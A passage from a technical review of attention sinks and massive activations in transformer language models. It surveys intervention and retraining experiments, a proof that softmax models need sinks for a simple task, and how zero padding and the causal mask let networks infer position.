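| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

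Pythia and Falcon perform worse without the first token but remain usable. Llama-2-7B needs several initial tokens to perform best, and Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because its training texts did not all begin with the same token. Without a consistent first token, training may have led the model to use several positions as attention sinks.

### What sinks might be useful for

The usual explanation, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed for image models, is that attending to a token with a very small value vector lets a head do almost nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this explanation as widely discussed.

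Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, give a clear example from Gemma 7B. One head attends strongly to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. The value vector of BOS is the smallest in their example, and that of the apostrophe is the largest. The head therefore makes a large change when its condition is met and hardly any change when it is not. (This head is in the first layer, before any feed-forward block has run, so the amplification described by Sun and colleagues cannot be what creates its sink.)

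Barbero and colleagues also propose a benefit for the network as a whole. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and with enough mixing the tokens' vectors become too similar to be useful. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token i at the input affects token j after L layers, and prove an upper limit:

effect ≤ Cᴸ Σ ᾱ₁ ᾱ₂ ⋯ ᾱ_L

The sum runs over all routes from i to j in L steps, one step per layer. Each ᾱ is the attention weight for one step of the route, summed over the heads, with an extra term if the route stays at the same token. C limits how much any layer can magnify its input. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, though a change to a token would alter them too.

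Attention sinks reduce the product of the attention weights along each route between tokens. If every head gives 80% of its attention to the BOS token, 20% is left for the other tokens. A route that moves between ordinary tokens three times then has only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the weight it would have if those tokens received all the attention.

To test the idea in Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues replaced one word with a similar one, such as "greatest" with "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed BOS from the text. They also predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would need stronger sinks, and they report that both predictions held in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained themselves. In the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, about 80% of the heads had strong sinks.

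The two explanations are compatible, because a head that does nothing also does no mixing, but the evidence that sinks benefit the whole network is weaker. Gemma learned to rely on BOS during training, so the extra mixing without it might result from this dependence rather than explain why sinks formed. The prediction about text length also seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that training only on predictions far into a text greatly reduces sinks.

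### Clamping the large channels

More recent experiments remove different parts of the system, and the results vary accordingly. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest channels at zero or at their typical value for the layer, for all tokens and throughout the network. The table gives the average share of attention on BOS and the loss per token:

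| Model | Attention on BOS before | Attention on BOS after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B, the intervention almost completely removed the sink but barely changed attention to the current and previous tokens. The model then did worse than uniform guessing over its vocabulary, which would give a loss of about 11.8.

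In GPT-2 and Pythia the sink remained, but the loss still rose sharply. Either the massive channels must have other uses in these models, or the intervention does other damage. Li clamped the channels for every token, including ordinary ones, which is much harsher than changing a few values once. Some of the rise in loss in Llama-3-8B may have the same cause, so not all of it should be attributed to the missing sink. Li also used only eight texts, though the differences are large. The three channels in Pythia-410m were the same ones McClendon and colleagues found.

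Li's results for Llama-3-8B somewhat support the idea that sinks limit disturbances. Li calculated how strongly the attention weights could temporarily amplify differences between tokens if the network applied them repeatedly. This measure rose from 1.41 to 7.44 when the sink disappeared. The calculation covers only the attention weights, not the feed-forward blocks or the residual stream.

The reason why GPT-2 differs from Llama may lie in how it forms its sinks. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and each head adds a constant vector b, called the query bias, to every query. The attention score for token j then includes the term

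b · kⱼ

where kⱼ is the key of token j. The term is the same whichever token is attending, so a large value at the first position attracts attention from everywhere. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the first feed-forward block turns the position vector of the first token into a massive activation whose key aligns with b. They then changed one part at a time:

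| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the first token's word content | 0.561 |
| Set the key weights for the three massive channels to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key weights for three random channels to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depends almost entirely on position, which agrees with the line-break experiment in Llama-2. But each part of this circuit is missing from some other model that still has sinks. For example, many models have no query bias. The role recurs across architectures, but the carriers and the mechanism that produces them differ.

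Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the massive channels contribute about a third of GPT-2's sink, while Li found that clamping such channels does not weaken it. Their different interventions may explain this. Ran-Milo and colleagues left the large values in the residual stream, so each normalization still shrank the rest of the first token's vector. Li removed the large values, so normalization would have enlarged the rest of the vector, and part of it may have attracted attention instead. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

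### Removing the heads that use a sink

If a head attends to the sink because it has nothing to contribute, removing the head should be harmless. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scored the heads of several models by their average attention to BOS on multiple-choice questions. Removing any single high-scoring head had almost no effect on accuracy. Removing the 12.5% of heads with the highest scores from Qwen3-4B lowered its average accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 64.9% to 64.3%. Removing the top 25% from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 63.1%.

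The damage was greater on other measures. Perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.71 to 20.55. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. The larger Gemma-3-12B, which also lost 12.5% of its heads, fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%.

A likely reason is that a head with a high average score can still be active on some inputs. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B attends to BOS most of the time and would look dispensable in a text without apostrophes. Li found similar behaviour in induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. On ordinary text, some of these heads in GPT-2 put between 79% and 97% of their attention on BOS. When Li gave the model a random sequence repeated exactly, induction heads switched their attention to the earlier copy. Sok and colleagues took their scores from the first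 step of answering multiple-choice questions, so they could easily have missed heads that matter later in a calculation.

Results from models that process video, sound and text together also suggest that not all sink heads are idle. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.755 improved the overall result on a test of audio-visual hallucinations by 1.36%, while removing one with a score of 0.776 worsened it by 3.91%. These examples come from opposite ends of the range of effects, and some of the difference may be noise, but the sink score did not predict the outcome.

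Yoo and colleagues also weakened the sink directly by setting the largest entry of its key to zero. Attention to the sink fell sharply, and accuracy on questions about videos fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. In a second model, SALMONN2+, accuracy fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. They argue that the sink's value vector, though small, adds a useful common direction to every token's output. The results are consistent with this, but accuracy could also have fallen because the models lost a place to put spare attention.

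### Sinks among image tokens

Models that answer questions about pictures can have additional sinks among their image tokens. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied ten such models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times the average attention per image token and lay outside the object the question was about. In seven of the models, these sinks together received between a quarter and four-fifths of the attention on the image.

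The keys of these image tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, these tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. With eight random keys of the same length instead, the share was at most 9%. An image token therefore becomes a sink if its key resembles one that the heads already attend to strongly.

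To remove the image sinks, they changed only the part of each key k that lies along the text sink's direction u:

k ← k − (k · u − m) u

where m is the median of k · u over all image tokens. The queries and values stayed the same. In the four models with strong image sinks and no limit on how far back their layers can attend, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer hardly moved. The attention that the image sinks had held went mostly to the text sink, which already did the same job. The image sinks had also contributed little before their removal. They held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors were small.

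The edit did make attention maps more informative. Before the edit, the image token with the most attention was never on the object the question was about. Afterwards, that token was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

When Zhang and colleagues applied the same edit to Gemma-4, its answers changed much more. Most of Gemma-4's layers can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, and a large image fills that window, so the question's tokens cannot attend to the text sink. Image tokens act as sinks instead. Their keys point in the usual sink direction, but their value vectors are of ordinary size and make up most of the attention output in those layers. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, instead of applying the edit, a third to a half of the question's attention in those layers returned to the text.

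## Whether language models need massive activations and attention sinks

Setting the massive activations of a trained Llama-2 model to zero ruins its performance, but this does not show whether language models need them. The model's other weights developed alongside these activations, so the model may depend on them without being any better for having them, as yeast depends on Vma11. A better test is to change the training conditions and see whether an equally good model forms without massive activations.

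Researchers have run many tests of whether language models need massive activations and attention sinks, and they disagree about what the results mean. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two occur together because of incidental design choices, and that designers can suppress either one without making the model worse. Vemula concludes that massive activations are functional, since they reappeared in a model built to make them unnecessary.

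This disagreement is partly about words. People who call a structure an artifact usually mean that a model can do as well without it, while people who call it functional mean that it does a job. Both can be true if something else could do the same job. Whether a model needs the job done is therefore a separate question from whether it needs a particular structure to do it.

### Training without massive activations

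Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the recipe at a time. They measured perplexity, the largest activation, and the sink ratio, which is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

Four of the models differ only in their normalization:

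| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (before each block) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The extra normalization limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. Before learned scaling, no entry of a normalized vector with 4,096 channels can exceed 64, so a block can no longer easily write a value in the thousands.

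DynamicTanh applies a function like tanh(αh) to each channel separately, so a value of 100 becomes roughly 1 without affecting the other channels. Unlike RMSNorm, it therefore doesn't make a token's vector nearly constant when the vector contains a massive activation.

All three altered models had peaks 7 to 41 times smaller than the standard model's, and their perplexity was no worse. Sun and colleagues give no error bars, so the small differences in perplexity may be noise, but the drop in the peaks is far too large to be noise. The sinks remained, and were more common with DynamicTanh. That model still used its first token as the sink, though Sun and colleagues did not work out how it did so without a massive activation.

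The size of the peak is also a poor indicator of model quality. Without weight decay, the peak rose to 12,275 while perplexity worsened slightly to 10.4 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. With twice as much training data, the peak fell to 1,848 while perplexity improved to 9.5 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3%. Sun and colleagues suggest that once the large values dominate the normalized vector, making them even larger changes almost nothing.

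Massive activations also do not require the feed-forward blocks that produce them in Llama. When Sun and colleagues replaced these blocks with additional attention layers, activations still peaked at 637 and the sink ratio was 73.9%. The large values built up gradually over several layers instead of appearing in a single block.

Changing the optimizer can remove the large values too. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, wanted a model that would still work after quantization, which means storing its numbers with only a few bits each. A single huge value stretches the scale so far that many ordinary values round to the same number. They made three changes:

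- They used Muon, an optimizer that, unlike Adam, updates each weight matrix as a whole.
- Their normalization step had one learned scale for the whole vector instead of one per channel.
- A learned matrix spread large values in the tokens' starting vectors over many channels.

They then trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution) was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models. After quantization to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The recipe added only 2% overhead to training.

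Park and colleagues found that attention in this model was also concentrated on specific tokens (attention sinks), although no massive activations had formed. This agrees with the results from the 7-billion-weight models, even though the method was quite different.

Changes to the architecture or the loss can also suppress the large values. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* reports that a redesigned block that omits the usual normalization layers reduces them without slowing training, and that the paper's methods work in models with up to 7 billion weights. *TWEO* adds a term to the loss that lowers the largest values from over 10,000 to under 20.

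Suppressing large values has sometimes made models perform worse. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed a "clipped" softmax that lets a head give some tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, Liao and Monz (2024) found that models trained with it did worse at full precision when they had to learn new tasks or handle texts of a different length from those in training. The original formula also did not work for models that predict the next token, but Liao and Monz developed a variant that does. The worse performance may therefore come from the original formula rather than from the absence of large values.

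### Training without attention sinks

Removing the sinks takes a more specific change. If a head uses a sink because it has to put its attention somewhere, it should stop once it has another way to contribute nothing. A gate provides one by multiplying the head's output by factors that the model computes from the current token's vector. When these factors are close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whatever it attends to.

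*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with such gates had no attention sinks after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. This was true of both ordinary models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

A gate also adds weights to the model, which might have been enough to change the result. Sun and colleagues addressed this by varying what the gate depends on and how much of the attention output it controls:

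| What sets the gate | What it controls | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no gate) | | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| The token's current vector | Each channel separately | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| The token's current vector | Each head separately | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| The token's current vector | All heads together | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (the gate is fixed) | Each head separately | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
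| The token's position | | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's starting vector | | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The sinks almost vanish only when the gate depends on the current vector, which reflects the preceding text, and can act on each head separately. A fixed gate hardly affects them. This strongly suggests that sinks serve as context-dependent off switches for individual heads, like the one in the apostrophe head of Gemma 7B. Training models with a gate provides better evidence than removing a sink from a trained model, because the gated models could have also learned to use sinks and mostly did not.

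The other approach is to let a head's attention weights sum to less than one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each token's weight independently, so they need not sum to one. No sinks emerged in models with up to a billion parameters. When normalization forced the attention weights to sum to one again, the sinks came back.

A smaller change to the formula adds 1 to the denominator:

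aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

The 1 acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. If 100 real tokens each score −5, together they receive only about 40% of the weight, and the rest goes to the extra token, which adds nothing to the output. As Vemula notes, Kaul and colleagues found that this formula removes attention sinks but not massive activations. Since sinks also form without massive activations, neither structure requires the other.

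Sinks tend to accompany good training. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a learning rate four times too low reduced the sink ratio to 18.6% and worsened perplexity to 11.8. But the gated models had hardly any sinks and were as good as the standard one, so sinks are probably something well-trained softmax models learn rather than a direct cause of their quality.

Attention sinks also depend on the size of the heads. When Sun and colleagues shortened each head's keys and queries from 128 numbers to 8, the sink ratio fell to 4.1%. They think short vectors leave too little room to separate the sink's key from the others. Perplexity also worsened to 11.3, but small heads have other disadvantages, so we cannot attribute this to the missing sinks.

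### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax model needs sinks to solve one simple task. Retraining cannot establish such a necessity, though it can show that a gated model works without sinks.

Each input begins with a start token that has no content. All other tokens have random content, and one of them, at a random position, is also marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens from the second one up to and including the trigger. It must output zero everywhere else. The apostrophe head follows a similar pattern.

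With a single attention layer, the output at position i is

Σₖ αᵢₖ V xₖ

where xₖ is the vector of token k, αᵢₖ is the attention it receives and V is the matrix that turns tokens into values. The weights sum to one. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that away from the trigger, the model often gives some ordinary token a noticeable weight, say 10%. Since the output there must be almost zero, V has to turn that token into almost nothing. (In a long input, several tokens might cancel one another out. The proof excludes this by looking at shorter inputs, where each token's weight can only be larger.)
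2. Content varies continuously, so V must erase a whole range of tokens, including two that differ in only one coordinate of their content.
3. Now place each of these two tokens between a start token and a trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But V has erased both, so the only remaining difference in the model's outputs lies along one fixed direction, that of the trigger's own value. One can always choose the coordinate so that this is not enough.
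4. The model therefore cannot give ordinary tokens noticeable weight away from the trigger. It has to put its attention on the start token, whose value can be zero because the average never includes it.

Formally, for any small ε and δ, there is an error level below which every one-layer softmax model gives the start token at least 1 − ε of the attention at all positions except the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ.

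Ran-Milo also shows that a model with ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without a sink. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the attention weights to sum to one, so all the weights can be zero at once. In experiments on inputs of 16 tokens, softmax models learned to put nearly all their attention on the start token, while ReLU models put almost none there.

The theorem covers networks much simpler than language models, made only of single-head attention layers without feed-forward blocks or residual connections. In a real transformer, another head or a later block might cancel an unwanted output. The theorem also assumes a worst-case error close to zero, whereas language models often make errors. For networks with several layers, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. When Ran-Milo trained a network with four layers of four heads,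 one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention, while other heads had strong sinks.

Even so, the proof explains why sinks are common in softmax models and rare in gated ones, which Ran-Milo explicitly exempts. The proof does not show that massive activations are necessary. The start token in this task is already labeled in the input, so a model can recognize its sink without a huge value to mark it.

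### An outlier in the protected stream

The most direct argument that massive activations themselves serve a function is that a large value formed in the protected, add-only stream of Vemula's split model.

Vemula measured the largest channel in two ways. One compares its average size with that of the median channel. The other divides its size at the first token by its average size over all tokens, so a result above 1 means that the large values favour the first token. These are the results for models with 290 million weights:

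| Model | Number of the largest channel | Size relative to median | First token relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 828 | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with query-key normalization | 550 | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Split, scratch stream | 22 | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Split, protected stream | 22 | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Split, protected stream, with fewer writes | 22 | 6.3 | 4.69 |

For the last row, Vemula made a penalty on writing to the protected stream six times stronger. The large value shrank slightly but became even more concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as a sign that the model relies on the feature and uses its limited writes for it.

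The model with query-key normalization weakens this conclusion. Its largest channel was about as small as the one in the protected stream and was almost absent at the first token, yet all the models ended with similar perplexities, between 55.4 and 57.7. If language models needed a large value at the first token, this one should have done worse. Vemula argues that earlier work had reduced only the size of these outliers, not their structure, but in this model the concentration on the first token also disappeared.

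The standard model's ratio of 1.01 means that its largest channel was about as large at other tokens as at the first. The protected stream can hardly have rebuilt a first-token outlier that a standard model of the same size did not have. Its outlier may have come from the split design itself or been copied from the scratch stream.

Vemula trained each model only once. The 290-million-weight models had much worse perplexity than the 160-million-weight ones (about 56 compared with 41), so they probably needed more training. Vemula reports no attention measurements, so the model with query-key normalization may still have had sinks. Sun and colleagues' most similar variant, which was 24 times larger, had sinks in 42% of its heads.

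### Whether massive activations serve training

If models do equally well without massive activations, it is unclear why ordinary training produces them so reliably. Their size is especially puzzling because normalization removes a vector's length before any block uses it. Chen and colleagues argue that length matters in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients, where it dampens the large gradients that attention sinks cause.

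Let x be a token's vector in the residual stream and g the gradient on its normalized version. Then the gradient that passes back through the normalization step satisfies

‖∇ₓL‖ ≤ γ ‖g‖ / rms(x), with rms(x) = ‖x‖/√d

where L is the loss and γ is the largest of the learned scaling factors in the normalization step. The longer the vector, the less a small nudge changes its direction, which is all that survives normalization.

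A sink collects more gradient when the later tokens' gradients point in similar directions. Suppose 1,000 tokens each put half of their attention on the first token. Any component their gradients share reaches it at 500 times its strength in a single token's gradient. Independent components partly cancel, so they add up to only about √(1,000 × 0.5²) ≈ 16 times the strength of one.

Measurements on trained models fit Chen and colleagues' account. Attention blocks amplify the gradient most at tokens with massive activations, and normalization then reduces it most at the same tokens, so the gradient in the residual stream usually changes little. But this would also be true if the vectors had grown long for some other reason.

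A more direct test is V-scale, which gives the model another way to weaken these gradients. It multiplies each value vector v by

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a learned constant. Sink tokens have unusually small value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If ‖v‖² is a ninth of C, for instance, the gradient along v falls to 28% of its original size, and the gradient in every direction at right angles to v falls to 10%.

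In a model with 300 million weights, V-scale reduced the gradient at the first token from about 40 times the average at the other early tokens to 5.6 times. Weakening only the gradients had a similar effect on massive activations and sinks, so the smaller value vectors cannot be the whole explanation. In models with a billion weights, perplexity was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without.

McClendon and colleagues tried to check the relation between length and gradient in their own small model. They removed large channels one at a time and multiplied the resulting gradient by rms(x). This product should stay constant if the gradient is proportional to 1/rms(x), and it stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing even the largest channel changed rms(x) by only about 5%. If the gradient did not depend on length at all, the product would still have varied by only about 5%, so the check hardly distinguishes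 the two possibilities.

There is little doubt about the formula, since it follows from the definition of normalization. The claim that vectors grow long because this dampens gradients is less certain. McClendon and colleagues point out that the formula sets only a minimum length for a given amount of damping. The formula cannot explain why massive activations stop growing and shrink later in training, which depends on weight decay.

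One of Sun and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict the gradient account. They trained a model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens but computed the loss only on its predictions from position 1,024 onwards. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, while the peak activation rose tenfold to 38,470. If sinks cause massive activations to grow, fewer sinks should mean smaller activations.

The contradiction may come from how Sun and colleagues measured the sinks. They always calculated the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, but training never scored this model's predictions at such early positions. At later positions, where all the scored predictions were, its heads might attend strongly to the first token and send large gradients back to it. Measuring attention to the first token from positions 1,024 to 4,096 would help settle this.

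The models with altered normalization also do not show whether the gradient account or an explanation based on the forward pass is correct. With DynamicTanh, a large value in one channel no longer weakens the gradient in the others, so massive activations should not form if the gradient account is correct. But a large value also no longer makes the token's vector constant, so they should not form if the forward-pass explanation is correct either.

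Even if the gradient account is right, it cannot explain why a trained model's performance collapses without its massive activations, because a model computes no gradients when it is only generating text. The collapse must come from the forward pass, in which the large values give the sink token a nearly constant key and value. A massive activation might grow because it dampens gradients during training, while the attention heads come to use the resulting constant vector. Replacing the large values with their averages in a trained Llama-2 model tests only the heads' use of that vector.

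### Which roles recur and which carriers are replaceable

The retraining experiments support three roles to different degrees:

| Role | Usual carrier | What has taken its place during training |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a head do almost nothing in some contexts | Attention sink | A gate on each head, or attention weights that need not sum to one |
| Giving the sink token a constant, recognizable key | Massive activation | A learned key and value in each head, or whatever the DynamicTanh model uses |
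| Weakening gradients at the sink token (unconfirmed) | Massive activation | V-scale |

The need for an off switch is the best supported. The off switch recurs in softmax models with very different designs, a simple version of the task has been proven to require it, and sinks largely disappear when another mechanism can do the job. The need seems to come from the softmax formula combined with the usefulness of heads that act only under certain conditions, and the sink is a replaceable way of meeting it.

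Massive activations are easier to replace. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* describes an experiment with the learned key and value in the table. McClendon and colleagues recount that the large values did not form once the model had these parameters. This suggests that the large values normally supply something close to a constant bias. No experiment so far shows that a language model needs a huge number to supply this bias, and chance largely determines which channels carry the number.

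Most of these comparisons rely on perplexity, but models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in particular abilities. Chen and colleagues' billion-weight models had almost identical perplexity, yet the one with V-scale was much better at finding the right fact among several similar ones hidden in a long text. At 8,192 tokens, it succeeded 62.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the standard model. On a harder test with a single hidden fact, it did slightly worse than the standard model at that length (73.5% compared with 75.7%). V-scale also changes the values that attention passes on, so the lack of massive activations may not be the cause of these differences.

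## Side effects of padding, masking, normalization and hardware that systems learned to use

Engineers designed zero padding around images, the causal mask, normalization and computer number formats for known purposes. Each also has side effects that its designers did not need, and some trained systems have come to depend on them. It is hard to say why massive activations exist, because nobody planned them, but we know where these features came from. The open questions are whether a system uses a side effect, how it does so, and what happens without it.

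### Zero padding and position in an image

A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, slides small filters over the picture, often 3 × 3 pixels. A filter has the same weights everywhere, so its output should depend on what it covers, not on where it is. But a 3 × 3 filter centered on an edge pixel would extend past the border, so without padding each layer would trim one pixel from each side. To keep the size constant, designers surround each layer's input with zeros, which is called zero padding.

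The zeros make the border recognizable. Take a row of pixels that all have the value 1 and a filter that averages three neighbours. Without padding, every output is 1. With a zero beyond the end of the row, the outputs from the edge inwards are:

| | Edge | 2nd pixel | 3rd pixel | 4th pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two layers | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |
| After three layers | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1 |

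The disturbance from padding spreads one pixel inward with each layer, so in a deep network, even a value far from the border can depend on how far away the border is.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much of this information a network contains. They froze networks that could already classify photographs and trained a small probe on their internal features. The probe had to draw the same pattern for every image, such as a ramp that brightens from left to right or a bright spot in the centre. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's drawing and the correct pattern:

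| What the probe received | Ramp | Central spot |
|---|---|---|
| The image's pixels | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| The image's pixels, with one ring of zeros added in the probe | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| The same, with two rings of zeros | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Features from VGG16, a convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Features from VGG16 without its padding | 0.38 | 0.36 |

On black images, which offer no clues about position, the probe scored 0.75 on the ramp with VGG16 and 0.99 with ResNet-152, a deeper network, so the information must come from the network itself. The probe also scored much higher when reading VGG16's last block of layers (0.66) than its first (0.10), which is consistent with the information spreading inwards from the border.

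The drop from 0.74 to 0.38 is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the padding also removes most of the network's spatial detail. If nothing else about VGG16 changes, the last convolutional layer's output for a 224 × 224 image shrinks from 14 × 14 to 2 × 2. The rings of zeros in the probe are a cleaner test because they add a border and change little else.

The same problem affects the networks that Islam and colleagues trained from scratch without padding. The segmentation score fell from 23.1% to 12.3%, and the score on one test of finding the most eye-catching region of an image fell from 0.78 to 0.36. Performance on both tasks evidently suffers without padding, but we cannot tell from these figures how much of the loss is due to missing position information.

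Other results suggest that networks use this information. Cropping a photograph slightly can shift the region that a network marks as most eye-catching, even though the objects in it look the same. Position is also easier to read from networks trained on tasks that depend on it. The probe's score on the ramp was 0.98 for a VGG16 trained on segmentation and 0.74 for one trained on classification. Training seems to strengthen the signal when position helps with the task, much like a secondary adaptation.

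*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a larger follow-up study of padding, found that position information can help or hurt performance, depending on the task.

### The causal mask and word order

An attention head computes a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Without a mask, a transformer therefore cannot tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains. Designers usually solve this with position codes, which either add a position-specific vector to each token or adjust the attention scores according to distance.

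The causal mask is there to hide upcoming words, but it also means that the first token can attend to one token, the second to two and the nth to n. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, tested whether this is enough to replace position codes. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights that predict the next token, and also trained models that have no causal mask and fill in missing words. The table gives perplexities, which are comparable only within a column:

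| Position codes | With causal mask | Without causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed wave patterns | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| Penalty for distance (ALiBi) | 12.51 | 4.00 |

With the mask, the model barely needs position codes. Without it, a model that lacks them fails almost completely.

The masked model without position codes uses word order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the text before the token to be predicted, the model's average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. Shuffling would not have changed the loss of a model that ignored order. Probes recovered almost no information about position from the first layer, but by the middle layers they did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors.

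Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, traced one form of the signal to plain averaging. In a network with small random weights, all attention scores are close to zero, so token n gives each of the n tokens available to it a weight of about 1/n. Suppose those tokens supply independent values v₁ to vₙ, each with mean zero and variance σ². The variance of their sum is nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

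Var((v₁ + … + vₙ)/n) = nσ²/n² = σ²/n

The output at the 10th token thus has a tenth of the variance at the first, and the output at the 100th has a hundredth. Each of a vector's 768 channels is roughly a separate draw, so the spread of their values gives the variance to within about √(2/768), or 5%. An error of 5% is half a position at the 10th token and 25 positions at the 500th. Haviv's probes were likewise accurate near the start of a text and less accurate later.

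Normalization does not erase this signal, because the attention block adds the average to the token's own vector, and rescaling the sum does not change the average's share of it.

Chi and colleagues could read positions from networks with random weights, so the signal exists before training. In a trained model, the lowest layer still followed the 1/n rule closely, but higher layers did not. The calculation therefore explains the signal available before training better than it explains what a trained model uses.

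There are at least two other candidates. One is a marker on the first token. If that token has a 1 in some channel and all others have a 0, the average in that channel is exactly 1/n. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* proposes the other, which is similarity. The averages at neighbouring positions include nearly the same tokens, so their vectors resemble each other.

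All three signals require tokens that differ. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove that if every token in a text is identical, a model without position codes gives the same output at every position, because an average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. Gelberg and colleagues also show that early in training, when the tokens' starting vectors are small and nearly alike, this limits how quickly such a model can learn patterns like attending to the previous word. Their models without position codes did consistently worse than those with rotary codes, which most current language models use.

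A finished model may not need the codes, though, which seem to be most valuable while the model is learning. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with rotary codes for 14,000 steps, removed them and trained it for another 2,000. The result matched a model that kept the codes for all 16,000 steps, and it performed much better on texts longer than those in training.

In long texts, the signal from the mask alone becomes faint, but recent models have another source. To save memory and computation, many of them let most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and reserve unrestricted attention for a few global layers. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the windows reveal distance. If a layer averages over the last w tokens, the outputs at two positions d apart share w − d of the w tokens in each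 average, so their expected similarity is

1 − d/w

up to a distance of w, and zero beyond it. With a window of 128, tokens 64 apart have a similarity of 0.5 anywhere in the text. With the mask alone, the corresponding figure is 0.97 at position 1,000 and 0.996 at position 8,000, which is hard to distinguish from the similarity of adjacent tokens.

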